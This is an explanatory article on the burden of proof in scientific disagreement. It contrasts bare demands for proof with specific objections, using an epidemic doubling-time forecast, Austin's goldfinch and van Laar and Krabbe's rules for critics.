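# Specific objections and demands for proof in scientific disagreement

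## Claims, objections and the burden of proof

In a disagreement about a scientific theory, one party puts the theory forward and another doubts it. Some critics name the equation, assumption or step of reasoning that they think fails and explain what is wrong with it. Others say only that nobody has proved the theory. Both kinds of challenge are common in journals, at conferences and in public arguments about science, but they leave the theory's defender in very different positions. Epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief) and argumentation theory (the study of how people exchange reasons when they disagree) deal with what a critic has to say before defenders owe an answer, and what sort of answer they owe.

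A claim is a statement that somebody puts forward as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. An inference step is a move from premises to a conclusion, and a long argument has many. A model is a simplified description of a process, often an equation, that lets people calculate what the process will do. A parameter is a number in the model that the modeller has to estimate or assume. The proponent puts forward the claim, model or argument, and the critic doubts, denies or objects to it.

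The burden of proof is the proponent's duty to support a claim when asked, or else withdraw it. Bodlović (2020) describes it broadly as an obligation to support one's position once an opponent challenges, rejects or contradicts it. Proponents therefore don't have to defend everything in advance. Critics have duties too, though scholars have studied them less. In *The burden of criticism*, van Laar and Krabbe (2011) use the title phrase for the obligations that critics take on by criticizing, such as explaining a doubt that puzzles the other side.

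### A forecast, and what "prove it" asks for

Suppose a forecaster in the early weeks of an epidemic uses the model N = N0 × 2^(t/T), where N is the number of cases on day t, N0 is the number at the start, and T is the doubling time in days. She sets N0 = 100 and T = 3, which gives ten doublings in 30 days. Since 2^10 is 1,024, she claims that day 30 will have 102,400 cases. Her premises are the two parameter values and the assumption that growth stays exponential for a month. The value of T is itself the conclusion of a second argument, based on the case counts of the past week or two.

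A critic who says "prove it" could be asking for any of three things. The strictest in form is a deductive proof, an argument whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. The forecaster can give one in a line of arithmetic, but it proves only that there will be 102,400 cases on day 30 if growth is exponential with these parameters. One of the parameters is the doubling time, which no one can deduce for a real epidemic.

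The critic might instead want conclusive evidence, which would leave no reasonable doubt about what will happen. For this claim, that would be something like a reliable count on day 30, which would come too late for the forecast to be useful. Or he might want some evidence, meaning anything that makes the claim more likely. Ten days of counts that lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, doubling every three days, would be enough, and a forecaster who has published a doubling time ought to have them ready.

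New information also affects deduction and evidence differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid, a property logicians call monotonicity. But a new fact can weaken the support that older facts gave a conclusion, even though the older facts remain true. Many findings about the epidemic could change the forecaster's reasons for believing that T is 3, but none would change the value of 2^10. Confusion starts when people switch between these senses of proof. A critic can ask for some evidence, receive it, and then complain that it isn't proof, and a proponent can present correct arithmetic as though it showed that the inputs were true.

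### Four replies to the forecast

*The Ways of Criticism* (Krabbe and Van Laar, 2011) distinguishes four acts: doubting a view, holding the opposite view, arguing for the opposite view and raising specific objections. People ordinarily call all four "criticism", but the forecaster will notice the difference as soon as she tries to reply.

"Prove it" is a bare challenge, a request for support that gives no reason for the doubt. The request is legitimate, and if she has published only a number, she owes the critic something. But it is hard to choose what to send. She could show the arithmetic, the case counts, the source of the starting figure or data from another country, and the critic may have had none of these in mind. Van Laar and Krabbe call this move a pure challenge and grade other challenges by how much more they reveal. They observe that a critic who makes a pure challenge directs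 the proponent to argue but gives no clue about which argument would help. Her best move is probably to give the evidence for T, since that is the shakiest number in the forecast, and to ask the critic what he doubts.

A critic who says "models are always wrong" is right about this model. With T = 3, the equation gives more than ten billion cases on day 80, which is more than the number of people alive, so exponential growth has to stop before then. But the remark is just as true of a model with T = 5, or of whatever rule of thumb the critic himself would use. His doubt is unfocused because he doesn't say which part of the forecast he doubts or what finding would answer him. The statistician George Box (1976) drew a more useful lesson from the same premise. He argued that scientists must look for what is importantly wrong, and that it is "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there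 are tigers abroad".

The forecaster can therefore ask how wrong the model will be by day 30, or work it out alone. In a region of ten million people, 102,400 cases is about 1% of the population, so a shortage of people left to infect would have slowed the epidemic only slightly. People staying at home might have slowed it a lot, and if the critic raises that objection, the two of them can discuss it.

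A critic who says "I deny it" makes a claim of his own, that day 30 will not have 102,400 cases, and the forecaster may ask him to support it. Until he does, the denial gives her no more to work with than "prove it" did. Van Laar and Krabbe note that a failed defence of the denial does not show that the proponent can defend the original claim. Another problem is that a denial of the exact figure is almost certainly correct, since even 102,399 cases would make it true. She should ask whether he expects more cases or fewer, and how many, and she should offer a range herself.

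The fourth critic says, "You measured T while testing was expanding; with T = 5 the figure is 6,400." His objection is specific because he names a parameter, gives a reason to distrust its value and calculates the effect of changing it, which is six doublings instead of ten and a sixteenth of the cases. The calculation shows the objection's materiality, or how much the conclusion changes if the objection is right. If he had argued for T = 3.1, the figure would have been about 82,000 and few hospitals would have changed their plans.

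His reason for doubting is that testing may have expanded. This is a counterconsideration, a possible fact that the proponent can try to rule out. The forecaster can now show that testing did not expand as he supposes, or that it expanded without distorting T. If she can do neither, she can change T.

### What the testing objection gives the forecaster to check

The fourth reply also includes a calculation for her. Suppose that the share of infections that tests detect is growing, and doubles every D days. Recorded cases then grow faster than infections, and the doubling times combine as 1/T(recorded) = 1/T(true) + 1/D. For a true doubling time of 5 days to look like 3, D has to be 7.5 days. Over a ten-day measuring period, the share of infections detected would have to rise about two and a half times. A health department's records might well show whether anything like that happened.

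In New York State in 2020, positive COVID-19 cases doubled every 1.97 days over the first 19 days of testing and every 3.42 days over the next eleven, according to *Lies, Gosh Darn Lies, and not enough good statistics*. In the same month, the total number of tests jumped from 308 to 3,200 in a single day and kept climbing steeply. The slower growth also began within days of the state's distancing order, so epidemiologists could not tell from the positive counts whether the spread had really slowed or the change in testing had affected the numbers.

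Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) tested the objection by simulation in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*. They simulated epidemics with a known number of true cases and varied how the authorities tested. When the detected share of true cases rose over time, estimates based on the growth of confirmed cases were too high. When laboratories ran more tests without detecting a larger share of true cases, the estimates stayed unbiased. The critic therefore needs the stronger premise that tests were finding a growing share of infections, which "testing was expanding" does not establish. Pitzer and colleagues recommend watching the daily number of tests and the percentage that come back positive, although that percentage can change for either reason.

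Another possible answer is that testing did grow but too slowly to matter. *Global convergence of COVID-19 basic reproduction number and estimation from early-time SIR dynamics* makes this argument, estimating the growth rate of testing capacity at about 0.02 per day and treating it as negligible beside the spread of the virus. A specific objection comes from the paper's own formula for the share tested after t days, 1 − exp(−kt). With k = 0.02, the formula gives about 2% on day 1 and 18% on day 10, and a ninefold rise in ten days is not obviously negligible.

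The objection that rising case counts merely reflect more testing is better answered with data that depend less on testing. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (*Challenges in control of COVID-19*, 2021) estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every 3 days on average before strong distancing measures, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days, whereas most early publications had given 5 to 7. They pointed out that the number of occupied hospital and intensive-care beds in Italy grew at a similar rate to confirmed cases, and bed counts depend much less on how many people get tested. They added that a burst of testing might distort the figures for a few days in one place, but was unlikely to do so for longer or in many countries at once.

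So the three-day figure held up well in the real counterpart of this example, and a critic who insisted on T = 5 for those countries would probably have been wrong. His objection would still have been usable, because both sides could tell which data were relevant to it. It also reveals an ambiguity in the forecaster's claim. If she meant recorded cases, and the detected share keeps growing at the same pace, the records could reach 102,400 on day 30 even though infections double only every five days. If she meant infections, the total could not reach that number by day 30 at that rate.

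### Correction when time is short

Science depends on criticism to find its mistakes. The philosophical case for this goes back at least to John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that arguing with people who truly disagree with us forces us to examine our beliefs, and that the beliefs that survive are better grounded. But according to the same entry, people often reject arguments against their entrenched beliefs without engaging with the content, and some leave a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Criticism therefore doesn't correct errors automatically, and it seems less likely to correct them when the proponent can't tell what she has to check.

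She may also have little time to check it. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* brought together eleven early studies of COVID-19, whose estimates of the mean doubling time ranged from 2.3 to 7.4 days. In the forecaster's equation, the shortest doubling time gives about 840,000 cases on day 30 and the longest gives about 1,700. Governments could not wait for the estimates to narrow. Pellis and colleagues found that distancing measures typically took at least nine days to show an effect in the data, and that confirmed cases could grow eightfold in that time.

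If the doubling time T really is 3 days, cases would grow eightfold during nine days of argument about the forecast. If it is 5 days, as the critic says, they would still grow about three and a half times. The forecaster and the critic might therefore agree to act at once while still disagreeing about T, and they can see this only because the critic gave a specific value.

One of two opposite errors here is doubt that no evidence could answer. A critic asks for evidence, is shown the case counts, and replies that counts are not proof. He is then shown the hospital data and replies that models are always wrong. He could continue like this until day 30 without risking anything, and his replies would work equally well whether the forecast was true or false.

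The other danger is that a forecaster tired of vague doubt may overreact and listen only to critics who can name the faulty step, supply the correct value of T and build a better model. Some sound criticism cannot meet those terms. Pitzer and colleagues found that a change in the delay between infection and the reporting of a result can bias the estimates while the percentage of positive tests stays roughly constant. Resolving that bias requires records of when each patient fell ill, when the test took place and when the result came in. An outside critic may have good reason to suspect such a change but no access to the records. If the forecaster demands the correct T, the critic can't supply it, and any error stays in the forecast. A fair division of the burden depends partly on who can get the evidence, and here that is more likely to be the forecaster or the health department.

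## Whether a doubt needs a reason

The forecaster's first critic said "prove it" and gave no reason for doubting her. Philosophers disagree about whether he needed one. The best-known argument that he needed a reason is in *Other Minds* (1946), by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin imagined someone who claims to know that a bird is a goldfinch and, when asked how, answers "by its red head".

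An objector can fairly reply that goldfinches don't have red heads, or that woodpeckers have them too. But Austin thinks an objector who says "that's not enough" must have in mind "some more or less definite lack", such as the eye-markings that a goldfinch should also have, and must be ready to name it when pressed. If he has nothing to name and keeps saying it, Austin calls that silly, or outrageous.

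Austin also limited how much evidence the claimant needs. "Enough is enough: it doesn't mean everything", he wrote. Evidence is enough when it leaves no room, within reason and for the purposes at hand, for a competing description of the bird. It doesn't normally have to rule out a stuffed goldfinch. Anyone who asks whether the bird is real needs a "special basis" for asking, some particular way in which this one might be fake. Austin compared philosophers who ask "is it a real table?" to a conjurer who asks a man in the audience to check that a hat is ordinary. The man sheepishly agrees that it seems all right, but he has no idea what to guard against.

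Naming a lack and having a basis for suspecting it are separate things. "It might be stuffed" names a possibility that nobody has checked, but it gives no reason to think that anyone has put a stuffed bird on this branch. Leite (2009), in *Austin, Dreams, and Skepticism*, gives examples of what would be a reason: the claimant wasn't wearing her glasses, or her neighbour often puts fake birds in nearby yards. The fact that people sometimes make mistakes would not be one. Leite also thinks that the claimant's purposes have little to do with it, since no purpose would make it sensible to cut the bird open in search of an alien spying device. (Whether high stakes should raise the amount of evidence required is a further question.)

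Austin was more generous to claimants than to objectors. He pointed out that people recognize the smell of tar, or a make of car from behind, without being able to say how, and he let them claim knowledge on that basis. In this passage he made no such allowance for an experienced birdwatcher who feels that something is wrong with the goldfinch but can't say what, and she could reasonably object to the difference.

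### Peirce and Wittgenstein on doubting everything

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher and scientist, had made a related complaint about René Descartes in 1868, in "Some Consequences of Four Incapacities". Descartes proposed to doubt whatever he could and rebuild knowledge from what survived. Peirce thought nobody can do this, because people begin an inquiry with all the beliefs they have, and if they give some up only as a formality, they won't be satisfied until they have formally recovered them. An inquirer may come to doubt something she started out believing, he added, but then she has a positive reason for doubting it.

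Peirce judges a doubt by whether it is sincere, which seems the wrong test for science. A referee who believes a paper's main result may still check it as though she didn't, and may find an error that way. Her pretended doubt is useful because it concerns something definite, such as a sample size, and she knows how to settle it. Descartes had no such specific point to check when he doubted the existence of the physical world.

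In *On Certainty*, notes from the last years of his life, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that doubting one thing depends on not doubting others. To doubt whether a bird is a goldfinch, a person has to trust her eyes, her memory of other goldfinches and her grasp of the word. If she doubts those as well, she can't test the original doubt or even say what it is. Wittgenstein compared the beliefs people don't doubt to hinges, which have to stay put for the door to turn. He also described a teacher who tells a pupil to stop interrupting with doubts about whether things exist, because those doubts don't make sense yet.

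These remarks show that nobody can doubt everything at once, but they don't put any particular belief beyond doubt. Wittgenstein accepted that the beliefs people treat as fixed can change. One of his own examples of a certainty was that nobody had ever been to the moon, and people first landed there in 1969, the year the book was published.

### The argument, premise by premise

Together these ideas make an argument against the critic who says only "that's not enough".

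1. To say that someone's evidence isn't enough is to make a claim about that evidence.
2. Anyone who makes a claim should have a reason for it.
3. The mere fact that people can be wrong is no such reason, because it applies equally to every claim, including the critic's.
4. A reason for doubt has to rest on something that the critic isn't doubting at the time.
5. So a critic with no particular reason for doubt isn't entitled to say that the evidence isn't enough, and a proponent who already has good evidence may keep her claim.

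Longworth (2016), in *Enough is Enough*, quotes the philosopher J. M. Hinton, who held that believing something is not known takes reasons, just as believing it is known does. This seems right, though people commonly treat doubt as needing no reasons.

The argument's doubtful premise is that the critic has made a claim. "That's not enough" is a claim, but "prove it" is a request. A critic who suspends judgement about day 30 has said only that the forecast hasn't persuaded him yet, not that it is badly supported, and the argument doesn't show that he must be persuaded. The conclusion also applies only to a proponent who already has good evidence, and the parties often disagree about whether the proponent does.

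### Two rules about who has to go first

In *Problems of Knowledge* (2001), Michael Williams contrasted two rules for when a person is entitled to a belief. Under a prior-grounding rule, nobody is entitled to a belief until she has adequate reasons for it. A challenger can then ask for reasons without giving a reason for his doubt, and ask again about each reason he gets. The proponent has to go on forever, argue in a circle or stop at something she can't support, and the sceptic claims to have won in all three cases.

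Under a default-and-challenge rule, people are entitled to many of their beliefs without arguing for them, until somebody gives a specific reason to think that a belief is false or was formed in an unreliable way. Williams compared this rule to a court that presumes innocence, and a rule that requires people to justify their beliefs first to a court that presumes guilt. Under the default-and-challenge rule, the challenger must also give reasons, and the questioning stops when he runs out of them.

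Williams defends the default-and-challenge rule on the grounds that it fits how people actually justify things and that the sceptic's argument depends on the prior-grounding rule. If the prior-grounding rule is only one philosophical theory of justification, then the sceptic's conclusion is a product of that theory rather than a discovery about human knowledge. A sceptic can reply that ordinary practice may be lax. That reply is hard to refute, but it also needs an argument, and the fact that people are normally satisfied with less does not show that their standards are too low.

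Robert Brandom gives a social version in *Making It Explicit* (1994). To assert something is to take on a commitment, and other speakers keep track of which commitments each person is entitled to. Speakers are normally entitled to claims such as "there have been black dogs" without first defending them. In Brandom's basic model, people challenge an assertion by making an incompatible one, which can itself be challenged. He calls two claims incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. This definition may be broad enough to cover "testing was expanding", which could be true while T was still 3, but "prove it" would not count as a challenge. Philosophers who write about the rules of dialogue, including Michael Rescorla, disagree about whether a critic must make an incompatible assertion.

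A reasoned challenge obliges the proponent to answer and limits what she can answer with. Leite gives the example of a person who has reason to suspect a mistake in her own calculation. She can't dismiss the suspicion by saying that the correct answer is 7 and she got 7. She has to check her working or ask someone else. Similarly, the forecaster can't answer a well-supported version of the testing objection with more case counts, which is why the hospital-bed figures mattered.

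### The stuffed goldfinch

The sceptic has a good reply to Austin, and it doesn't involve doubting everything. Kaplan (2022), in *Austin's Way with Skepticism Revisited*, puts it in three lines:

1. You don't know that the bird is not a stuffed goldfinch.
2. If you don't know that, you don't know that it is a goldfinch.
3. Therefore you don't know that it is a goldfinch.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion seems to have to reject a premise. Longworth (2017), in *J. L. Austin*, explains why both premises are tempting. The habit of asking "how do you know?" suggests that people who know something can show it, and the claimant can't show that the bird isn't stuffed. But she does know that if it's a goldfinch, it isn't stuffed. (According to the course handout *PASS symposium on Other Minds* (2003), a stuffed goldfinch isn't a goldfinch.) So if she knew that it was a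 goldfinch, she could deduce that it isn't stuffed, which is what she apparently doesn't know.

The red head doesn't help her rule out that the bird is stuffed, because a stuffed goldfinch has one too. Suppose that one in every thousand goldfinch-like objects on garden branches is stuffed. The chance that this one is stuffed is still one in a thousand after she notices its red head. If she knows it isn't stuffed, she knows it from something other than the red head.

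Austin never said which premise he would reject. Kaplan thinks Austin would have rejected neither and would have dismissed the idea that he had to choose. In an earlier paper, which Leite discusses, Kaplan suggested that, in Austin's view, we neither know nor fail to know such things. On this reading, we may rely on them in thought and action exactly as if we knew them, but we have no duty to defend them.

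On Leite's reading, Austin can simply say that we do know. The claimant has background information that nobody has any interest in fooling her with a stuffed bird, that nothing like that has happened around here, and that the branch was empty five minutes ago. None of this shows that the bird is alive, as seeing it fly away would. But it lets her conclude that the suggestion that the bird is stuffed has nothing in its favour, and Leite sees no reason not to say that someone in that position knows. He gives up the idea that whoever knows something can show it, so he can accept the sceptic's second premise.

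For scientific disputes Leite's version looks more useful, because it explains where the claimant's entitlement comes from. Gustafsson (2020), in *Making the Best of Austin's Goldfinch*, objects that the reply Kaplan attributes to Austin doesn't explain what makes some challenges appropriate and others outrageous, which a proponent facing a critic would want to know. Longworth also finds Kaplan's earlier reading odd, because it would let a person have proof that there is a goldfinch, and proof that goldfinches aren't stuffed, without being able to combine the two. Williams, in *Kaplan's Way with Skepticism* (2022), thinks Austin was more radical than Kaplan allows and was questioning the very idea of a theory of knowledge.

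### When nobody objects and the claim is still wrong

In *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism* (1984), Barry Stroud objected that Austin had described when it is appropriate to challenge a claim, not when the person making it knows it is true. Asking whether a goldfinch is stuffed may be rude or a waste of time, but the person who said it was a goldfinch may still not know that it is one.

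Stroud borrowed an example from Thompson Clarke about wartime plane-spotters. They learn from a manual that a plane with features x, y and z is an F. A rare type, the G, has the same three features, but the manual leaves it out because including it would make quick identification too hard. A spotter sees x, y and z and reports an F. She has followed her training, and none of her fellow trainees would challenge her. But she doesn't know that the plane is an F, because what she has seen fits a G equally well.

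The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) defends Austin by noting that he was careful to separate false or nonsensical remarks from merely inappropriate or impolite ones, so it would be surprising if he had confused them here. Leite also defends Austin, replying that he was stating principles he himself accepted, not collecting data about what people say, and that Stroud gives no reason to think those principles are wrong.

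Neither reply fully deals with the plane-spotters. There is a good reason to doubt the report, namely that Gs exist, and the people who wrote the manual know this, but the spotter has never heard of it. Longworth distinguishes knowing that there is no reason for suspicion from not knowing of any. A person may dismiss a suspicion once she has found out that there is no reason for it, but if she merely hasn't come across one, she can dismiss it in good faith and still be wrong. Longworth accuses Leite of confusing the two when he applies Austin's view to dreams. On Longworth's own reading, answering every reasoned challenge that anyone can raise is necessary for knowledge but doesn't guarantee it.

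This matters for science even if scientists don't care much about the word "know". A lack of specific objections to a theory counts in its favour only if the critics could have found them. If the critics all learned from the same manual, the lack of objections is weak evidence for the theory.

### A theory that nobody has tested yet

Suppose the forecaster now proposes that the virus spreads more slowly in warm weather and that the epidemic will therefore end in June. Her evidence is that cases doubled more slowly in five warm cities than in five cold ones. The critic isn't convinced but has no specific reason.

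The default-and-challenge rule can't cover every claim. If it did, the forecaster would be entitled to her theory until her critic found a reason to doubt it. But somebody else could explain what happened in the same ten cities by how crowded they are, and a third person by how much each city tested. Both would be as entitled to their theories as she is to hers, although only her theory gives any reason to expect the epidemic to end in June.

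The goldfinch claim had much better support than the forecaster's. For Austin, recognizing a bird means seeing a likeness to something noticed earlier, and the claimant has seen goldfinches before. The forecaster has no earlier epidemics of this virus to compare with this one. Austin also denied that someone who has made sure a bird is a goldfinch is predicting anything. If the bird later explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf, he argued, we don't say that the person was wrong, because we don't know what to say. But if cases are still doubling in July, the forecaster's theory will clearly have been wrong.

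The forecaster also lacks the kind of background information that Leite's account relies on. Leite says explicitly that a person may not dismiss a possibility just because she happens to have heard nothing in its favour. The claimant knows from years of experience with gardens that stuffed birds are rare in them. Nobody has yet looked into what else might differ between the ten cities, so the forecaster can't say that there is no reason to suspect crowding or testing.

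Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the difference. Suppose one new explanation in ten is right, a right one always produces a pattern like hers, and a wrong one is accompanied by such a pattern one time in five, through luck or some other cause. Out of 100 new explanations, the 10 right ones and 18 of the 90 wrong ones would fit the data, so her theory would have 10 chances in 28 of being right, or about 36%. The critic can calculate this without knowing which other cause is at work. In the goldfinch case, the background information alone put the chance of a live bird at 999 in 1,000.

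So a critic may doubt a new theory without a specific reason, and he can fairly ask the forecaster, "What else could explain this, and have you checked?" He should still believe her about the ten cities. Austin held that we are entitled to trust what people tell us unless we have a concrete reason not to, which covers her report of what she counted but not her explanation of the counts.

### Which claims start with the benefit of the doubt

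Some parts of a theory can therefore have the benefit of the doubt while others do not. In the original forecast, the arithmetic has it, as do the health department's statement that it recorded 100 cases and the practice of reading a doubling time off a logarithmic plot, which people have used on many kinds of growth. A critic who disputes any of these should say what is wrong with it. But the forecaster has to argue for the assumption that growth will stay exponential for a month, and for the step from recorded cases to infections when testing has only just begun, even if no one has found a fault in either.

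The same goes for the critic's own assertions, such as "testing was expanding". New instruments and old methods applied to a new kind of data are in the same position as new theories.

A theory can earn the benefit of the doubt by passing tests that it could have failed, carried out by people who would have reported a failure. It then becomes a presumption, which critics may challenge if they give a reason. The danger is that its defenders will stop listening to such reasons. Longworth recounts that John Cook Wilson, who taught Austin's teacher H. A. Prichard, thought he knew that non-Euclidean geometry was impossible. Mathematicians had already proved that it is consistent if Euclid's geometry is, which was a very definite reason to doubt his view.

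## What a challenger owes when asked to explain a doubt

Critics may doubt a new theory without a specific reason, but they need one to reopen a presumption. In either case, the proponent may ask them to explain their doubt. Van Laar and Krabbe worked out rules for this situation in their paper on the burden of criticism, which they presented at a conference in 2011 and published in *Argumentation* in 2013.

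Their example is a conversation about a test tube. Bruce says it contains no living organism. Wilma asks why not, and he answers that the tube contains no phosphorus. She asks whether he is sure. Bruce gives no evidence and asks her why she doubts the investigation.

Van Laar and Krabbe think Bruce can ask Wilma to explain her doubt without dodging her question, because he still owes her the evidence and has only put it off. Her answer may show what they have to settle first. If Wilma suspects that the instrument misses small amounts of phosphorus, Bruce should talk about detection limits, but those limits are irrelevant if she suspects that somebody mixed up the tubes.

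### Four features of a criticism

Before setting out the rules, van Laar and Krabbe describe criticisms by four features: focus, norm, level and force. The focus is whatever the critic aims at. Wilma could doubt that the phosphorus is missing, or she could doubt the unspoken premise that nothing lives without phosphorus. She could also criticize Bruce's wording, Bruce himself or the circumstances in which he speaks. *The Ways Of Criticism* (2010), a conference version of their earlier paper, gives telling someone not to argue about Burma because he has never been there as an example of a personal criticism.

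The norm is the standard that the critic appeals to. Some norms separate reasonable moves from fallacies, others separate good arguments from weak but legitimate ones, and a third kind belongs to an institution, such as a court's rules of evidence. A referee who complains of a small sample usually means that the argument is weak, and an author who takes this as an accusation of cheating has mistaken which norm the referee is applying.

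The level of a criticism is whether it addresses the subject itself or the conduct of the discussion. "Is there really no phosphorus?" is about the tube, while "we agreed not to reopen that today" is about the conversation. The force of a criticism is the kind of act the critic performs, which may be a request, an assertion or a whole argument.

Proponents who misjudge one of these features often answer the wrong question. If Wilma wants to know whether Bruce counts a dormant spore as a living organism, she is criticizing his wording, and another phosphorus test won't help her.

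### From "are you sure?" to a usable doubt

Criticisms also differ in directiveness, van Laar and Krabbe's term for how much the proponent can learn from a criticism about what would answer it. "Are you sure?" is a bare challenge and has very little directiveness. A bound challenge adds a counterconsideration, as when Wilma asks whether arsenic might be taking the place of phosphorus. Bruce can then show that it isn't, or argue that even if some organisms could live on arsenic, this is no reason to think that there are any in the tube.

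Wilma doesn't have to believe in the arsenic. She can explain her doubt with a cautious assertion, an idea Van Laar and Krabbe borrow from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A critic who asserts something cautiously means only that nothing the proponent has shown rules it out, and she doesn't have to prove it.

If Wilma says flatly that there is life in the tube, she makes what van Laar and Krabbe call a strong denial, as in the forecaster's case. This is no more directive than plain doubt, and neither is a weak denial, in which she says only that Bruce hasn't shown there is no life and probably won't. A strong denial becomes useful when she gives an argument for it, such as that she put microbes in the tube herself and they can live on arsenic.

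An argued challenge, which gives a reason for doubt, is the kind to use against a presumption. For example, biologists normally presume that life is made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulphur. If Wilma wants to question that, she can cite recent findings as a reason to doubt it.

The example was topical because researchers had reported in December 2010 that a bacterium from a Californian lake seemed able to use arsenic in place of phosphorus. Other laboratories contradicted the finding in 2012, and *Science* retracted the paper in 2025. Wilma would still have been right to bring it up in 2011, because she would have been giving Bruce something that biologists could check.

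### Three replies, and when the critic has to answer

Bruce can reply to a doubt by asking Wilma to explain it, to argue for the opposite, or to justify raising it. Whether she must answer depends on what she had already accepted. Van Laar and Krabbe treat some propositions, such as the axioms in a particular piece of mathematics, as fixed for the whole discussion, so challenging them is a fallacy. A critic can withdraw her acceptance of a presumption, but she has to give reasons for doing so. She can freely withdraw her acceptance of a claim she merely let pass, perhaps by not objecting when she heard it, and the same rules apply to it as to a claim she never accepted.

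| The proponent's reply | Claim the critic never accepted, or only let pass | Presumption |
|---|---|---|
| "Explain your doubt" | Allowed, but the critic may decline | Allowed, and the critic must answer |
| "Argue for the opposite" | Allowed only if the critic denied the claim; she must then answer | The same |
| "Justify raising this at all" | Not allowed | Allowed, and the critic must answer |

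If Wilma never accepted that the tube lacks phosphorus, she can say she isn't convinced without explaining why. This breaks no rule, because building the case is Bruce's job. She has to keep her own position consistent and respond to what he offers. Van Laar and Krabbe add that explaining would still be better, since it brings a resolution closer, and they hold her responsible for disclosing the considerations behind her doubt as far as she is aware of them.

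This seems the right place to draw the line. If critics broke a rule by staying silent, Bruce could escape his duty whenever a critic couldn't put a doubt into words, even though Bruce's evidence about the phosphorus would be no better.

Presumptions are different, since Bruce may have agreed to the discussion only because certain things were settled. Once Wilma stops accepting that life needs phosphorus, his argument can no longer persuade her, and he needs to know what she now believes to decide whether to continue and from what starting point. She therefore has a duty to tell him specifically what she now believes, which is something like a duty to state Austin's "definite lack."

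"Justify raising this at all" is a request about the discussion. Wilma has to show that it is legitimate to reopen the question here, for instance because the field has changed. She doesn't have to show that life without phosphorus exists. Often she can use the same findings that explain her doubt, and then the two of them can go back to discussing the tube.

### Thwarting, and the proponent's version of it

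A critic who challenges a presumption but refuses to explain why commits what van Laar and Krabbe call the fallacy of thwarting. She denies the proponent a premise he was counting on and gives him nothing to replace it with. Van Laar and Krabbe compare her to the peevish answerer in Aristotle's *Topics*, who refuses to grant what he should.

The proponent's matching fallacy is shifting the burden of proof. Bruce commits it if Wilma merely doubts that the phosphorus is absent and he demands that she prove it is present, which she hasn't claimed. Van Laar and Krabbe apply this even to presumptions, so a critic who questions whether life needs phosphorus must explain the doubt and justify raising the issue, but need not prove that life can do without it. Bruce also shifts the burden if he makes Wilma justify her right to doubt something that nobody had accepted.

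When Bruce asks, "What makes you think there could be phosphorus in it?", he could be asking for an explanation or demanding proof, and the wording may not show which. One way to tell is whether he treats the challenger's lack of evidence as proof of his own claim. If he does, he has shifted the burden of proof.

Critics can also go wrong by accepting an argument and then challenging its conclusion as though they hadn't. If Wilma has granted that there is no phosphorus and that this is a good reason to think there is no life, she has to take something back before she can doubt the conclusion. She can either stop granting that there is no phosphorus or say that the premises, taken together, no longer seem a good enough reason.

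The weakness of these rules is that they reward a proponent for calling his claim a presumption. Van Laar and Krabbe count a claim as a presumption if the parties agreed on it at the start, if it is common knowledge in their institution or accepted there for practical purposes, or if it follows by an accepted argument from other presumptions. But people disagree about what is common knowledge, especially in young fields. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) examined rules that would assign the burden by a claim's form, by how strongly people believe it or by the consequences, and concluded that none of them helps. Scientists are somewhat better off than philosophers here, because many of their methods have a record of past successes and failures. When the parties can't agree on a claim's status, it seems safer to treat it as open, since the proponent then has to give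 evidence that he ought to have anyway.

### Owing an explanation but no proof

Michael Rescorla reached a similar position from the debate about default entitlement. In *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009), he sorts philosophers into two camps. Those he calls dialectical foundationalists, among them Williams, Brandom and Leite, let some assertions stand by default. Dialectical egalitarians hold that every assertion needs a defence once someone challenges it, and Rescorla broadly sides with them.

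He then has to deal with the sceptic's endless requests for reasons. In *Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009), he argues that this regress isn't worrying, and he combines his egalitarian view of dialogue with a foundationalist view of justification. On this combined view, a person could be justified in a basic belief without having argued for it and still owe an argument to someone who asks.

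Rescorla still places some burden on the challenger. In a passage that van Laar and Krabbe quote, he imagines someone who doubts a speaker's claim to have a physical body. The doubter must explain the doubt to help the speaker find premises they both accept. Van Laar and Krabbe agree and add that the doubter must also justify raising the question, if asked.

Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, gives an example of an explanation that is far from a proof. Diane says that the Earth is a globe. Steve rejects this and explains his doubt by claiming that the government fabricated the evidence. His explanation is useless as an argument, because Diane accepts none of it, but it tells her which belief to attack. She can also use it against him by pointing out that a government willing to fabricate evidence might have invented the flat-Earth theory as a distraction.

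Steve has met his duty to explain by saying "the government made it up", but his doubt is no more credible than before. A duty to explain therefore filters out very little bad criticism, and a physicist whose critic questions the conservation of energy can reasonably want more before she spends an afternoon on it. The extra duty to justify raising the question is useful here, because Steve's explanation does not show that anything in the field has changed.

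Bodlović would let Steve choose between explaining and arguing. He is stricter about practical presumptions, which people adopt because a mistake in one direction would do more harm than a mistake in the other. A court presumes a defendant innocent, and a prosecutor can't meet his burden by explaining why he suspects her. Similarly, if a laboratory treats every untested vaccine batch as contaminated, a manufacturer who disagrees should bring test results, however well he can explain his confidence.

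### Answering "why?" with "why not?"

Some philosophers of science seem to reject this division of labour. Critical rationalists, who follow Karl Popper, think science advances by refuting conjectures and that nobody can support conjectures in the way people usually imagine. David Miller wrote in *Critical Rationalism* (1994) that a critical rationalist who is asked why he thinks a hypothesis is true will answer "Why not?"

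Van Laar and Krabbe read this "why not?" as a request for an explanation, which a proponent may always make, though it sounds like shifting the burden of proof. They do so because Miller goes on to say that he is inviting people to name some disadvantage of the hypothesis, not to give reasons against it. They also note that Popper lets a theorist wait for a refutation, in which a false prediction shows that the theory is false, but expects the theorist to act as his own opponent in the meantime.

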